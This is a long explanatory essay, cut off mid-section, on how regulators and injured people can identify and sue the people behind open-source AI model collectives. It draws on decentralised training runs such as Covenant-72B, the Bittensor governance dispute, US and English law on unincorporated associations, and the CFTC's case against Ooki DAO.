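# Holding open-source AI model collectives accountable when no company stands behind them

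## What a model collective is and why the usual defendant is missing

An open-source AI model collective is a group of people who build an AI model together and release it to the public, with no company owning the project. Some collectives are loose groups of volunteers who know one another only from a chat server. Others have registered an association or a foundation, and some pay their participants in digital tokens. People may use the models in research, in commercial products or on a private laptop, and some of those uses cause harm. A regulator who wants the model changed, or an injured person who wants compensation, has to name somebody, because an order or a judgment can bind only a human being or a body that the law treats as a person. The choice is usually obvious with a commercial model, but with a collective it can be unclear whether there is anyone to name.

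### What goes into a release

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training software adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Open weights are published so that anyone can download and run the model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 projects, uses a somewhat fuller definition of an open model that also requires the architecture (the plan for combining the numbers), an open-source licence and documentation.

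Open model releases usually leave out the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. This matters for accountability because an outsider with the weights can run the model and watch it fail, but can't tell from them what data it was trained on.

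Producing such a file involves several jobs. People collect and clean text, write or adapt the training code, and supply the computing power, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which is the expensive part. Pre-training on the bulk of the text produces a base model. In post-training, people refine it with example questions and answers, human ratings of its output and sometimes filters against harmful text. Others test the result. Then someone decides which version to release and uploads it. A person with the power to do this is a maintainer. A contributor supplies code, data, computing power or money but does not decide on releases.

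The upload goes to a host, a site that stores and distributes model files for others. The largest, Hugging Face, held almost two million models when Linåker and colleagues wrote. Strangers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or use it to train a smaller one, and many upload their own versions. An integrator, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product, may start from any of these copies.

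When a company builds a model, one employer is responsible for most of the work up to the upload. In a collective, each job may be done by a different person in a different country, and a defect can enter at any stage. The people involved may not know where it entered, because someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model knows little about how others trained it, and the original group may see little of what happened to it afterward.

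Computing power used to be the exception, because a large training run needed one data centre and so had one identifiable operator, but that is changing. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that often share a name. Distributed training spreads a run over several distant sites under one organisation. Decentralised training uses computers provided by a community, with no central coordinator. Both depend on methods that let each site work alone for longer between exchanges of results, which can cut the intensity of communication by a factor of up to 500. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over ordinary internet connections, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

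Training is permissionless when anyone may add a computer to the network without approval. The other machines check a newcomer's work by cryptographic proof, and if one drops out, the rest carry on. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network of this kind might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". By their account, though, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, and later runs have had named organisers. One is Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, which left the network hosting its training run in April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

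### Five forms a collective takes

The loosest form is an informal group. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord, where volunteers set out to copy OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, write that it had no formal membership and that anyone who said they belonged was a member. Nobody was paid for the work and donors supplied the computing power, yet the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest publicly available English language model.

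The BigScience workshop was informal too, though much better connected. It grew out of talks between Hugging Face and two French public computing bodies. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes 30 working groups that decided by consensus. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the resulting model, reports that more than 1,200 people registered. The participant map in *BigScience*, which covers those with at least one traced contribution, shows 308 people, so a sign-up list is a poor guide to who built a model.

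A registered association is somewhat easier to hold accountable. LAION, which publishes large image and text datasets as well as models, is a German registered association (*eingetragener Verein*). LAION's *Privacy Policy* gives the association's name and a Hamburg address for complaints about personal data. In 2023, Gulf News found that the association consisted of a high-school teacher and a small team of unpaid volunteers, with a budget of perhaps $10,000 from donors and "LAION" pencilled on a mailbox. It has since grown and now counts 21 people on its core team.

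Other groups set up a foundation or nonprofit, or join an existing one. EleutherAI set up its own institute in early 2023, saying that most contributors could not keep up serious research on top of a forty-hour job. The institute started with three named leaders and a board of directors, and now has 15 full- and part-time staff. But EleutherAI says its Discord server "does not strongly differentiate" between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators, so some of the community still works outside the legal body. RWKV, which a developer started under the handle BlinkDL, joined the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

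A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync, and a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Voting rights usually come with a governance token, which holders can also buy and sell. Bittensor is the largest token network for AI by market value. According to Bittensor's *The network*, it consists of many separate markets called subnets. The owner of a subnet sets a task, "miners" perform it, "validators" score the miners, and the network pays all of them in a token called TAO.

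Token holders do not currently run such a network. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, there is no on-chain voting, and protocol changes go through three keys that all belong to the Opentensor Foundation. A plan for wider control exists, but Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, still lists it as not deployed.

Economic power was concentrated as well. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that in the median of 64 subnets, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, the tokens that participants lock up to gain influence. This figure calls for some caution because Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which is active in the same field, their data stop in February 2025, just before a major change to the system, and one holder can have several wallets.

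Finally, there is the lone or pseudonymous publisher. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 individuals who make and share image models with no company behind them, six of whom distributed their models only through private Discord servers. Their example of what can go wrong is GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber fine-tuned on posts from an online forum and put on Hugging Face for anyone to download. One person is not a collective, but outsiders often cannot tell whether an account name stands for one person or ten, and anyone who wants to sue faces the same obstacle either way.

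It is hard to say how common each form is. Linåker and colleagues found that governance in their 14 projects was typically formal to some degree, which suggests that a well-known model usually has some organisation behind it. But they sampled mature, heavily used models, so their study would not have included a small anonymous release.

### What the law looks for

Legal personality is a body's capacity to own property, owe duties, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies and German registered associations gain it when they are registered, but a group on a chat server does not gain it by becoming large or famous.

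In most common-law countries, a group that shares a purpose but has not registered as a legal entity is an unincorporated association. On the traditional view, it has no legal existence apart from its members, so a member or trustee has to hold its money. Many legislatures have softened this rule, to very different degrees.

If the members carry on a business together for profit, courts in many legal systems will treat them as a general partnership, whether or not they meant to form one. Partners are normally personally liable for the partnership's debts, while members of a non-profit club do not usually owe its debts just because they belong to it. Members' liability can therefore depend on whether a group that gives its model away, but takes donations or issues a token, is in business.

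When several people are liable for the same harm, their liability may be joint and several, which means that each can be made to pay the whole sum. Suppose four people owe an injured person $100,000 on these terms and only one has any money. The injured person can collect all $100,000 from that one, who must then pursue the other three for their shares and bears the loss if they cannot pay. The rule protects victims, but it also makes the most solvent and visible member of a group the natural target, however little that member did.

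Duties owed before any harm are distinct from liability after it. A duty to test a model, document its training data or report a serious incident applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a regulator usually enforces it. Liability arises once harm has occurred, and the injured person usually has to bring the claim. The two require different defendants because only someone who controls the release can perform the duties, while compensation has to come from someone with money. The first may be a penniless maintainer behind a pseudonym, and the second a rich donor with no power to change the model's documentation.

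These questions seldom come up with an ordinary company, because a single body has everything a claimant needs in a defendant. The claimant can sue it by name and serve court papers at its address. It has assets and often insurance. It keeps records of who approved the release and what the tests found, and a judge can order its directors to act and punish them if they refuse.

Collectives tend to have some of these and lack others. Early EleutherAI held nearly all its discussions in public, searchable channels, which left a better record than many companies would volunteer, but it had no registered body to receive a summons. In 2023, LAION had a name and an address but hardly any money. Bittensor has a great deal of money, and an identifiable foundation holds the keys to the protocol, but a person harmed by a model from one of its subnets would still have to show what the foundation had to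 do with that model.

Nobody can recall open weights once other people have copied them, whether a company or a collective released them. That problem does not belong on this list, because it comes from publishing the weights, and a better-organised publisher would still have it.

### An invented example

In this invented case, forty people release a text model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, not blockchain tokens). They have registered no company, association or foundation. Three are maintainers, who can publish a release; one uses a legal name and two use pseudonyms. Twelve others vote on the group's decisions, and the remaining twenty-five contribute occasionally. The group holds $180,000 in donations.

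The size of the training run follows from these figures. Developers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, single steps of arithmetic on a computer, and a common rule of thumb puts the total for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP.

A software firm, the integrator, downloads the model and builds it into an app that calculates doses of medicine. A patient receives a wrong dose and suffers $1.5 million of damage. The example doesn't specify whether the error came from the original training, a change the firm made, or the app around the model, because that would be disputed in a real case. It also doesn't specify the country, though many of the answers depend on it.

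The patient will first seek compensation from the firm, a company with a name and an address. If the firm is solvent and liable, the patient may never need to know who made the model. The collective becomes relevant when the firm has gone bankrupt or blames the model, or when a regulator wants the model itself corrected. The collective's donations would cover 12% of the damage, provided someone could establish who holds them, and the patient would have to recover the other $1.32 million elsewhere. Three people can publish a corrected version of the model, but a court could at the outset address only one of them by name.

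## Finding out who controlled the release

It is better to start with the powers that somebody must have used to produce the release, and then find out who held each one, than to list everyone who worked on the model, because most of them could not have prevented the harm. The result is a control map, which lists the powers, the people or bodies that held them on a given date, and the records that prove it. The date matters because people leave projects, hand over passwords and lose access. EU guidance on free software also ties responsibility to control of releases, so a regulator can use the same map.

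The claimant first has to establish which file caused the harm. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the integrator's copy has the same hash as a file on the host, the two are identical and the original publisher is the right party to investigate. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone retrained the model, because converting a file to another format also changes the hash.

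Seven questions then cover most of what a claimant needs to know.

| Who could... | Records that may answer the question |
|---|---|
| start the training run? | Cloud bills, grant applications, chat logs from before the launch |
| choose the data? | Change history of the data scripts, the storage account that held the dataset |
| admit or reject contributions? | Repository permissions, logs of the system that scored or admitted participants |
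| stop the run? | Administrator access to the servers, chat logs from earlier interruptions |
| publish the weights? | Release accounts on the host, upload history, signing keys |
| change the rules? | Voting records, administrator roles, keys that authorise upgrades, domain records |
| collect money? | Token allocations, donation accounts, records of grants and investments |

The settings of a repository, where developers keep their shared code, show who can accept changes. A signing key is a secret number that a maintainer uses to mark a release, so that others can check who issued it. Domain records show who registered the project's website, although registrars often withhold the name from the public.

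An account's permissions and logs show what it could do and what it did, but they don't identify the person using it, since maintainers sometimes share accounts. The list of people who controlled a release should also include anyone who could have blocked it, even if they never tried to.

Token allocations may not show who controlled a release. Concentrated stakes in Bittensor's subnets suggest that large holders control how a subnet scores and pays its participants, but a large holder may have had nothing to do with a particular model.

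### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, is a useful test because its developers let strangers supply the computing power and described the run in detail. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb from the invented example puts the computation at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which matters under the EU AI Act.

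Anyone could join without approval, but each participant, or peer, needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which few hobbyists own. In each training round, every peer started with the same complete copy of the model and trained it for 20 minutes on its assigned share of the data. It then calculated how much the model's weights had changed, compressed this update more than 146-fold, and uploaded it to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a cloud company.

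A validator, a program that scores the updates, decided which of them counted. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, set out the method, which they call Gauntlet, after using it on an earlier model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures the change in loss, the model's error in predicting text:

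score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here θ is the current weights, Δ is the peer's update, D is a small sample of data, and β is a number that scales the update down. A positive score means the update reduced the error. The validator also compares the improvement on the peer's assigned data with the improvement on other data. This is how it detects copying, since a copied update has no particular advantage on the data assigned to the peer that submitted it. The validator keeps a running ranking because single scores are noisy. It also runs quick checks that each peer has submitted on time and is still synchronized with the others.

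The peers then downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the average to their own copies. Updates the validator left out had no effect on the model. Whoever ran the validator therefore had far more control over the model than the peers who supplied the computing power.

This selection also explains why the published participant counts differ. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted updates from at most 20 of them, with an average of 16.9. Over the whole run, at least 70 different peers contributed. In the model card, the description published with the weights, Covenant AI cites "20+ independent contributors", which is close to the number active at one time and far below the total.

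The number of people could be higher or lower than 70, because Lidin and colleagues counted network identifiers. They call the figure a minimum because an identifier can change hands, but one operator can also register several, a form of cheating that Gauntlet is meant to discourage.

It is easier to tell who held the other powers. Six of the nine people who wrote the technical report list Covenant AI as their affiliation. The team chose the training text, prepared it in advance and put it in online storage for the peers to download. When fewer peers joined than planned, the team held the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) flat for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress stalled, it cut a second learning rate from 1 to 0.65. It also did the final fine-tuning, on 14.8 billion tokens, away from the network.

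An organisation account named 1Covenant published the weights on Hugging Face under an Apache licence. The upload history for *Covenant-72B-Chat*, Covenant AI's fine-tuned version, shows an account called "joellidin", which matches the name of the report's lead author. In *checkpoint one*, Templar Research, the pre-training arm of Covenant AI, wrote of "our future training runs" and of its own engineering team. Together, these details are strong evidence that one organisation controlled the release.

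Lidin and colleagues do not say who ran the validator. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of peers whose updates counted. If the larger run worked the same way, blockchain records should show which wallet that validator used, but somebody would still have to connect the wallet to a person. A claimant would also want to find out who controlled the subnet creator's wallet, because under the rules that Lui and Sun describe, the creator receives 18% of the tokens newly issued to the subnet.

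Any peer could leave at any time, but the spare participants made each one easy to replace. Cloudflare could have caused far more disruption because every update went through its storage. It therefore belongs on the map among those with the power to stop the run, though it had no say over the data or the release.

### The argument over who ran Bittensor

Covenant AI, which trained the model on Bittensor, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's promise of having no single controlling entity "a lie". According to The Block, he accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the three people who authorise network upgrades. Dare also alleged four punitive acts: cutting off new tokens paid to Covenant's subnets, removing its moderation powers in its own chat channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure,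 and selling tokens to put pressure on it. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell 15% within two hours.

The next day, Steeves denied suspending the subnets' emissions. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions". He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because they were not running, and that this affected their payments just as anyone's trades would. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily removing Dare's ability to delete posts that he described as honest criticism, but said he later restored it. He said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the charge about the upgrade keys.

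Dare had an interest in blaming someone else for the split, and TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that several prominent subnet owners publicly rejected his account. TAO Daily, which covers the Bittensor community, also ran *The Bittensor Schism* under a headline that raised the possibility of a $10 million "rug pull", slang for insiders cashing out and abandoning a project. The headline does not establish that this happened.

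Even in his denial, Steeves confirmed that he was a funder, that he traded in the subnets' tokens and that he could restrict what Dare did in a chat channel. A claimant could check much of the rest, since the blockchain records token sales and payments, and the chat service may have a log of changes to moderators' powers. Bittensor's own documentation assigns all three upgrade keys to the Opentensor Foundation. This contradicts the claim that no single entity controls the network, whether or not Steeves personally directs the people who hold the keys.

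However, control of the network is different from control of the model. Someone who could cut off payments might have driven the peers away and so ended the run. Steeves is also connected to the method, having co-written the 2025 paper on Gauntlet, which lists his affiliation as the Opentensor Foundation. None of this shows that he chose the data for Covenant-72B or approved its release. A person harmed by the model would do better to start with Covenant AI, which published it in March, even though Covenant AI left in April. A regulator that wanted the network's rules changed would start with the foundation.

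### Many computers, one organiser

Distributed training can involve as many machines and countries as decentralised training, but one organisation coordinates it, whereas decentralised training has no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which was trained across several data centres. OpenAI coordinated the work, so it is easy to name who was responsible.

They also distinguish two ways in which a network can remain centralised. In algorithmic centralisation, all the machines synchronise through one server, while in operational centralisation, an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors it. Covenant-72B largely avoided algorithmic centralisation, since peers downloaded the chosen updates from one another's storage, but it had a good deal of operational centralisation.

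*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor project as permissionless, but the term covers only who may join. Participants can register at any time, after which a central program, the orchestrator, assigns each one a part of the model and determines when to merge the results. Quinque and colleagues chose this layout over a peer-to-peer one so that the orchestrator could monitor every interaction.

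These projects also tend to have investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million in venture capital. Investors normally know whom they paid and what they got in return, so funding records may identify an organiser even when the software was designed to run without one.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, are less optimistic. They describe an "accountability gap", in which nobody can identify a responsible person, and an "incapacitation gap", in which the responsible person is known but cannot change the running system. They argue that decentralisation need not be complete at any level to create these gaps, because the effects of partly decentralising the model, hardware and ownership accumulate. They cite Covenant-72B as an example of highly decentralised training.

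Judging by the technical report, that run is a weak example of the first gap. The second gap is harder to dismiss, because Covenant AI cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The argument about accountability would also be stronger for a project whose organisers hid their names and let strangers run the validator.

### When each participant has only a part

Every peer in the Covenant-72B run had a complete copy of the model, so any of them could have leaked it. By contrast, Agora, a system that the company Pluralis Research described in July 2026, splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each participant's machine only one. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), no single party ever possesses the full weights.

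They tested the system on Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model they trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Text passed through the model's seven stages in order, and corrections to the weights travelled back along the same route.

Pluralis ran every machine in the first and last stages and four machines in each of the middle ones, so it had machines in all seven stages. It also kept the periodic backup copies. No single machine held the whole model, but the company could apparently have assembled it.

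Pluralis also had most of the other powers. It alone trained the model for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, and only its machines did the averaging that kept copies of the same stage consistent. A Pluralis server called the Authorizer controlled who could join and issued short-lived credentials, so the company could expel a participant by not renewing them. Pluralis could have ended the run by switching off its machines in the first stage, since no one else had a copy of that stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

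Their longer-term aim is a network from which nobody can extract the weights. If that worked without a central company, it would matter much less who published the weights, because there would be no complete file to publish. People could use the model only through the network, so the claimant would need to know who admitted machines to it and directed requests to them.

Such a design would make the model harder to examine but easier to disable. To examine the complete model, an expert would have to reach at least one holder of every stage. To disable it, a court would have to reach every copy of only one stage, because the model cannot run with a stage missing. Those copies might still be in a dozen countries, but a court could not disable a model this way if its full weights had been published.

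A split model can also leave better records than a loose volunteer project. The Authorizer's database linked contributor accounts to machines, stages and recent activity, and another Pluralis program recorded which machines were present over time. The company counted 612 internet (IP) addresses that asked to join and 208 that got in. These figures don't count people, but together they give an investigator somewhere to start.

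### Putting names to pseudonyms

Investigators often have an account name but not the person's legal name. Guessing is risky because publicly naming the wrong person can harm them and may be defamatory. The lawful route is usually a court order against a company that has more information, such as the host, chat service, domain registrar or cloud provider.

In the United States, an injured person can often sue "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform for the account holder's details. English courts make a similar order, named after *Norwich Pharmacal*, a 1973 House of Lords decision. It can require someone who became mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify that person. Delivering the court papers to the person or group is a separate step.

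The answer may contain only an email address and some IP addresses, in which case the claimant needs a second order against the email or internet provider. Many companies delete connection logs after a while, so a claimant should ask them early to preserve the records. A person who used a privacy network and a throwaway email account may remain unknown.

Tracing payments often gets investigators closer to the people who controlled the release. Anyone can follow transfers between addresses on a public blockchain, but the addresses do not include names. Investigators usually link an address to a person when that person exchanges tokens for ordinary money, because regulated exchanges have to check their customers' identities and a court can order them to disclose those identities. This may fail if the holder never cashes out, or if they send the tokens through a service that mixes different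 people's funds.

Payment records are worth checking even when a project asks for no names. In the Covenant-72B run, peers could join without identifying themselves to the organisers, but each needed storage at Cloudflare, which would normally have an account and billing details for its customer.

Courts limit these orders because anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a claimant to try to notify the anonymous writer and to produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the claimant's need to identify the writer. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's supreme court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the weighing. Both cases concerned statements posted online, and it is not settled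 how much of this protection extends to someone who anonymously publishes model weights.

Privacy law also limits what a claimant can obtain. The US Stored Communications Act generally prevents a platform from giving a private litigant the contents of messages, though it allows the platform to disclose account details. The claimant therefore has to get private chat logs from someone who took part in the conversation. EU data-protection law covers account records and often IP addresses, so a disclosure needs a legal basis and should go no further than the claim requires. A request to identify the two people who could publish a model is much easier to justify than a request to identify every member of a chat server.

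### The control map of the invented example

In the invented example, A is the maintainer with a known legal name, and B and C are the two pseudonymous maintainers. Suppose the patient's lawyers have read the public channels and the repository, and A has handed over the group's private records. The lawyers could then draw up this map for the day of the release.

| Power (invented example) | Who held it | Record |
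|---|---|---|
| Start the run | The three maintainers and twelve voting members, by majority vote | Vote in the group's chat |
| Choose the data | B | Change history of the data scripts |
| Admit or reject contributions | A, B and C | Repository permissions |
| Stop the run | A | Administrator access to the rented GPUs |
| Publish the weights | A, B and C; C uploaded this version | Permissions and upload history on the host |
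| Change the rules | The three maintainers and twelve voting members | Earlier votes |
| Collect money | B | Account behind the donation page |

The patient can already name A, who can publish a corrected model. But B chose the data and controls the $180,000. So even in a group of three, the patient would have to seek a correction order against A and compensation from B.

The lawyers should seek B's identity first, because the payment company behind the donation page has probably checked who opened the account, while the host may have only an email address for C. The lawyers also have a reasonable case for identifying C, because C uploaded the file.

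It is harder to say whether the twelve voting members controlled the release. They helped decide that the run should go ahead and could have changed the group's rules, but none of them could publish or withdraw a model alone. Whether voting is enough to make them liable depends on how the law classifies the group. The remaining twenty-five contributors had none of the seven powers, so the patient has no good reason at this stage to ask a court for their names.

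## Suing the group itself

A claimant who knows A's legal name could sue A, but suing the collective has some advantages. One case can cover the whole group and reach its shared money, and the claimant can start before identifying every member. In the United States, the collective's lack of registration is often less of a problem than it sounds.

### When an unregistered group can be a defendant

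In California, an unincorporated association is two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether for profit or not. *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) describes a more practical test that the state's courts also use. The members must share a purpose and operate under a common name, and fairness must require the court to treat the group as a legal entity. Fairness requires this when, for example, someone who dealt with the group says it violated their rights, so most claimants can meet this part of the test. A group that qualifies can sue and be sued under the name it uses.

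The federal definition is almost the same but leaves out the word "lawful". A federal court first applies the law of the state where it sits. If that state doesn't let people sue associations by name, a claimant can still do so in federal court, but only to enforce a right under the US Constitution or a federal statute. This exception helps a federal regulator more than an injured person, whose claim for negligence or a defective product normally arises under state law.

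California courts have refused to treat street gangs as associations because the gangs had no common lawful purpose, so a collective formed to write malware might be harder to sue by name than one that makes an ordinary text model. It is unclear how strictly courts will apply this requirement. In *Niantic v. Global++* (2019), a federal court in California treated a group of hackers who distributed unauthorised versions of mobile apps as an association without examining whether their purpose was lawful.

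English law still does not treat an unincorporated association as a legal person, so a claimant generally cannot sue it in its own name and has to sue the members or officers who committed or authorised the wrong. The claimant can also sue one or more members as representatives of the rest, provided they all have the same interest in the claim. The judgment then binds everyone represented, but the claimant needs the court's permission to enforce it against someone who was not a party. This procedure is poorly suited to a collective in which one person chose the data and another only fixed the documentation, because their defences would differ.

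Parliament has made exceptions. For example, claimants can sue a partnership in the firm's name, and the word "person" in a statute normally includes unincorporated bodies. In *R v L* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors could charge a 900-member golf club over a heating oil leak. So in England, too, an authority enforcing a statute may be able to take legal action against a group that an injured person could not sue.

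### How a company became Ooki DAO

The best-known American test of these rules concerned a trading platform. From June 2019, a company called bZeroX ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let anyone bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and move funds held in the software. In August 2021, it transferred these keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. Holders of the governance token then voted on how to use the keys. The platform continued to charge fees, which went into a common treasury.

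The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had been open about their reasons. The law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the later complaint, in which one of them said the company would have no way to comply with regulators' demands "because we've given it all to the community".

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar trading, responded with two cases on 22 September 2022. In the first, it accused the company and the founders of offering trades that the law allows only on registered exchanges, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check customers' identities. They settled for $250,000, according to *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2023). In the second, the CFTC sued Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association for continuing the same business.

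### Serving papers through a chat box

Service is the formal delivery of court papers to a defendant, and a court normally cannot proceed without it. Ooki DAO had no address, officers or registered agent, so the CFTC submitted its papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted them in its online forum, and asked the court to accept this as service. The DAO confirmed on its official Twitter account that it had received the complaint. People also discussed the case in the forum, and the DAO held a non-binding vote on how to respond.

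The judge approved the method, but four outside groups asked him to reconsider. They were the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, a group of lawyers and developers called LeXpunK, and the DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for blockchain-based finance. They took part as friends of the court, so they could argue points of law without becoming defendants.

The DeFi Education Fund (2022) objected that the CFTC had notified the wrong people. The CFTC blamed token holders who had voted during a particular period, but the forum where it posted notice was open to anyone interested in the project, and it had not shown that those voters read the forum. The fund also argued that voting did not create an association, just as answering a Twitter poll does not make the respondents a legal body. It added that someone who voted only to change the DAO's name had not agreed to sell unlawful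 trades.

The CFTC wanted the judge to leave the dispute over the DAO's legal status for a later stage, but the fund foresaw that if nobody appeared for the DAO, there would be no later stage at which to contest it.

The CFTC replied in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Amicus Curiae Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that it had sued one entity and did not have to serve every member. It denied that it was suing a piece of software. Token holders had voted to rename the DAO, release money from the treasury and approve a budget for marketing, development and legal costs. They could have set up a registered body to limit their liability, but had chosen not to.

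On 20 December 2022, the judge ruled for the CFTC. He found mutual consent because anyone who did not want a vote could have sold the token or given it away. He also found that the members shared the common purpose of governing the DAO, even if they abstained or voted against a proposal. He distinguished the street gangs because running an exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules. On fairness, he reasoned that "someone must be responsible" when the platform was allegedly operating in breach of federal law.

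The finding of consent is rather weak for people who bought the token only because they hoped its price would rise. But the comparison with a Twitter poll is also weak, because a poll does not control a treasury or administrator keys. The fund argued that the founders or others still had to carry out the voters' wishes, but the complaint alleged that the votes determined how the keys were used, and the judge accepted that allegation at that stage. The same point would matter in a case against an AI collective, because a group whose votes decide which model to release looks much more like an association than one whose maintainers only ask for opinions.

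On the question of notice, the judge relied on *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), in which a federal appeals court allowed service by email on a business that had chosen to be reachable only that way. The public could likewise reach Ooki DAO only through a chat box and a forum. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022) reports that the judge first learned that some token holders lived in the United States when the CFTC mentioned it at a hearing on 7 December. Bean and Kistner turned out to hold tokens, so he ordered the CFTC to serve them also. Their lawyer accepted the papers on their behalf only as individuals and said that neither could vote any longer.

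The judge held that the chat box and the forum met the legal standard, and he called the extra step "a belt-and-suspenders procedure". A claimant against an AI collective would be wise to take the same extra step, since another judge might be less willing to rely on a chat box alone.

### A judgment against an empty chair

Ooki DAO never answered the complaint, so the CFTC asked for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond. The judge first had to establish personal jurisdiction, the court's power over the defendant. This usually depends on the defendant's connections with the place where the court sits, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) explains that connections with the United States as a whole were enough because the federal commodities statute allows service anywhere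 in the country. The platform was open to American users, and token holders had voted from the United States. Kistner had also acted for the DAO and Bean had advertised the platform on Twitter while they were in the country.

On 8 June 2023, the judge imposed the statutory penalty for each of three violations:

3 × $214,514 = $643,542.

He also permanently banned the DAO from offering such trades and from most other activity in the markets the CFTC regulates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) required the DAO to take down the web pages through which it offered the trades. It required the same of any American web host or domain registrar that received notice of the order. These companies also had to preserve records and tell the CFTC about other sites the DAO controlled. The website was still online five days later, according to Baker McKenzie.

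The judge attributed the DAO's silence to a "strategic decision". The law firm Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* suggests instead that anyone who appeared would have had to pay for a defence that benefited everyone, and would have admitted to holding tokens, which might have made them a target for the whole penalty. In DL News' *Feds grab win against Ooki DAO*, the lawyer Zach Rosenberg similarly said that an appearance "would have drawn a bullseye on a DAO member's back". This explanation seems better than the judge's. The September vote shows that the members could discuss a response, but it gave none of them a reason to put their own name on one. Members of an AI collective would face the same choice, especially those who use pseudonyms.

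The outcome has limited weight as precedent, although the CFTC (2023) called it "precedent-setting". In a default, the judge assumes that the properly stated allegations in the complaint are true, and here the judge declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed findings of fact. A federal trial court's rulings do not bind other judges even after a full trial. Because four well-resourced opponents had argued against the reasoning about associations, it is likely to carry more weight than the finding that the DAO broke the law. But that reasoning also rests on the CFTC's factual allegations, which nobody tested in evidence.

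The CFTC does not appear to have announced collecting any of the money. Giancarlo and colleagues note that it had told the court it would enforce a judgment only against the DAO's own assets. At the time, an unverified website put the treasury at more than $3 million, over four times the penalty. But the CFTC would have needed the treasury's private keys, and Kramer Levin thought the people who held them were probably outside the United States and unlikely to cooperate.

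The CFTC seems less likely to bring such a case now. Michael Selig, one of Giancarlo's co-authors, has since become its chairman. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in August that he had told staff to work with developers of blockchain-based finance software on lawful ways to offer it. Other regulators and private claimants can still use the argument about associations.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

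Ooki DAO could still alter its software, so it was at least able to obey an order to stop. Tornado Cash was a harder case. It is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Its developers built it from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change or delete the central contracts.

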